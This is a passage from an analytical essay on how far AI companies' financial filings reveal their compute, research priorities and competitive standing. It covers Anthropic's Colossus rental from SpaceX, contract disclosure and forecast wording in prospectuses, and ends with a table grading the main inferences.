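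Time lags make the comparison even less reliable. The compute a company had in December 2025 may not be what it used for a model it released eleven months later, and Anthropic added all of Colossus 1 in between. The lag is even longer for capital spending.

The way a developer uses its compute matters too. A simple version is:

effective research compute = total compute × research share × algorithmic efficiency

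Better training methods and software raise algorithmic efficiency, which is how much a developer gets from each unit of computing. Anthropic used about 60% of its 2025 compute spending for research. If OpenAI used 50%, and these shares also applied to the chips each company had at the end of the year, OpenAI would have had 870,000 H100-equivalents for research and Anthropic about 710,000. Anthropic could have closed that gap by being 22% more efficient. Financial records would not show such an advantage, because a better training method isn't recorded as a purchase.

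Staff changes are just as hard to see in financial records. 虎嗅网 reports that xAI's team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a model, shrank from more than 20 people to fewer than five in the year to May 2026. Eight co-founders also left. Losing 15 researchers would hardly change the payroll of a company the size of SpaceX, but it could easily affect Grok more than adding 50,000 chips would.

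Data can be valuable without costing much. According to the same report, xAI spent months training its coding models on answers from Anthropic's Claude, and also accidentally deleted some of its core training data. The Claude answers would appear in the accounts as an ordinary software bill, if at all, and the deletion wouldn't appear.

Spending is probably a better guide to which companies can afford to compete than to how close rivals rank. Even the first use needs care, because Chinese companies have built competitive models on much smaller budgets. xAI had about half as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025, and Musk reportedly thinks xAI is falling behind, but its staff losses and technical problems would explain that just as well as having less compute.

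### One contract in two companies' filings

The Colossus rental also illustrates selective disclosure. US companies must file any contract on which their business is "substantially dependent." In late May, SEC staff asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing its Anthropic agreements. SpaceX replied that it didn't have to, partly because either side could end them on 90 days' notice and partly because it could easily find other customers for the capacity. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares this reply with the two companies' later filings.

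SpaceX described the terms of its agreement with Anthropic in its June prospectus. In later filings, it doesn't name Anthropic and says only that customers can generally give notice after "a number of months," which covers both the original terms and the longer ones. The share of revenue from "Customer B," apparently Anthropic, rose from 19.5% in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third.

SpaceX's filings showed that one customer was becoming more important, but not that the contract had changed. The new price and notice dates appeared in Anthropic's October prospectus. SpaceX may well have followed the rules, and Cape Fear Advisors thinks its original argument accounts for the difference. Researchers should still check the other party's disclosures whenever possible, because two companies can have different reasons to disclose the same contract.

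### Legal protection and wording for investors

Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, investors generally can't win a private lawsuit over a public company's forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings, or if the investors can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. The law covers management's plans as well as financial forecasts, so Amazon can tell investors that it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 without much legal risk if it ends up spending less.

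This protection doesn't apply to initial public offerings, which gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be careful in its prospectus. But careful wording can make a statement nearly impossible to disprove. In the November amendment, Anthropic wrote that it may soon reach its own threshold for dramatic AI-driven progress, though no existing model had crossed it. That statement wouldn't be false even if Anthropic didn't reach the threshold for two years.

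The same passage warns investors about a risk, which protects Anthropic if something goes wrong, and tells them that the company may be close to an enormous technical advance. 凤凰网 notes that skeptics could dismiss it as promotion. Anthropic would have reason to include the passage whether the breakthrough was six months or six years away, so the passage is only weak evidence that a breakthrough is near.

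Statements that hurt the speaker deserve more weight. Musk has a strong incentive to tell investors that Grok is competitive, but little reason to tell his engineers that it isn't unless he believes it. In August, he reportedly renamed an internal chat "Sell compute because we can't compete." This evidence reached the public through anonymous accounts, and Musk may have been exaggerating to motivate his staff, but it is still more informative than a slogan in a prospectus.

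### Is spending harder to fake than talk?

One reply is that very large spending commitments should reveal what executives really believe. A chief executive can promise to lead the world in AI without spending anything, but a company that signs a $110 billion take-or-pay contract will owe the money even if it doesn't use what it ordered.

A company's binding contracts are good evidence of how much computing it expects to need. Anthropic's contracts are much better evidence of its expectations than any remark by Amodei, although lenders and shareholders carry part of the risk that those expectations are wrong.

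Financial records are less useful for showing what a company's computing is for. Spending can distinguish between two strategies only if it would be a worse deal under one of them. A company that buys chips to train models and then changes its mind can rent them out, and during a shortage it may make a profit. SpaceX made nearly the same point to the SEC when it argued that it could easily find other customers for its capacity. Its chip purchases were expensive but did not commit it to using the chips to train Grok.

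A disclosed research share distinguishes the strategies better than total capex does, mainly because a company can't recover what it spends on research. Once a developer has used a month of computing on experiments, it can't rent that month to someone else. But developers decide for themselves what counts as research, so the research share is easier to manipulate than reported chip purchases.

### How well the main inferences hold up

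The grades below apply to what financial records show by themselves. Some of the weak or unsupported inferences may still be true.

| Inference | Grade | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic expects to need much more computing | Supported | It will owe minimum payments even if it doesn't use the capacity |
| Research was a high priority for Anthropic in early 2026 | Supported | It took most of the compute budget while customers were short of capacity |
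| Renting out computing is now the largest part of SpaceX's AI business | Supported | One tenant provides about two-thirds of that revenue, if Bloomberg identified it correctly |
| Anthropic rented Colossus 1 mainly to serve customers | Weak | Amodei's remarks and the usage limits point that way, but the accounts don't show how it used the chips |
| SpaceX has stopped trying to build a leading model | Weak | The rental has grown, but Grok is still in development and either side can leave in 2027 |
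| The developer that spends more will have the better model | Weak | Compute matters, but so do efficiency, staff, data and timing |
| Rising capex means a company is building to train stronger models | Unsupported | Capex would rise about as much if it were building for customers |
| AI has sped up Anthropic's research | Unsupported | The same accounts would be likely either way |
| One developer spends more on safety research than another | Unsupported | The reported breakdowns don't separate it, and there is no shared definition |
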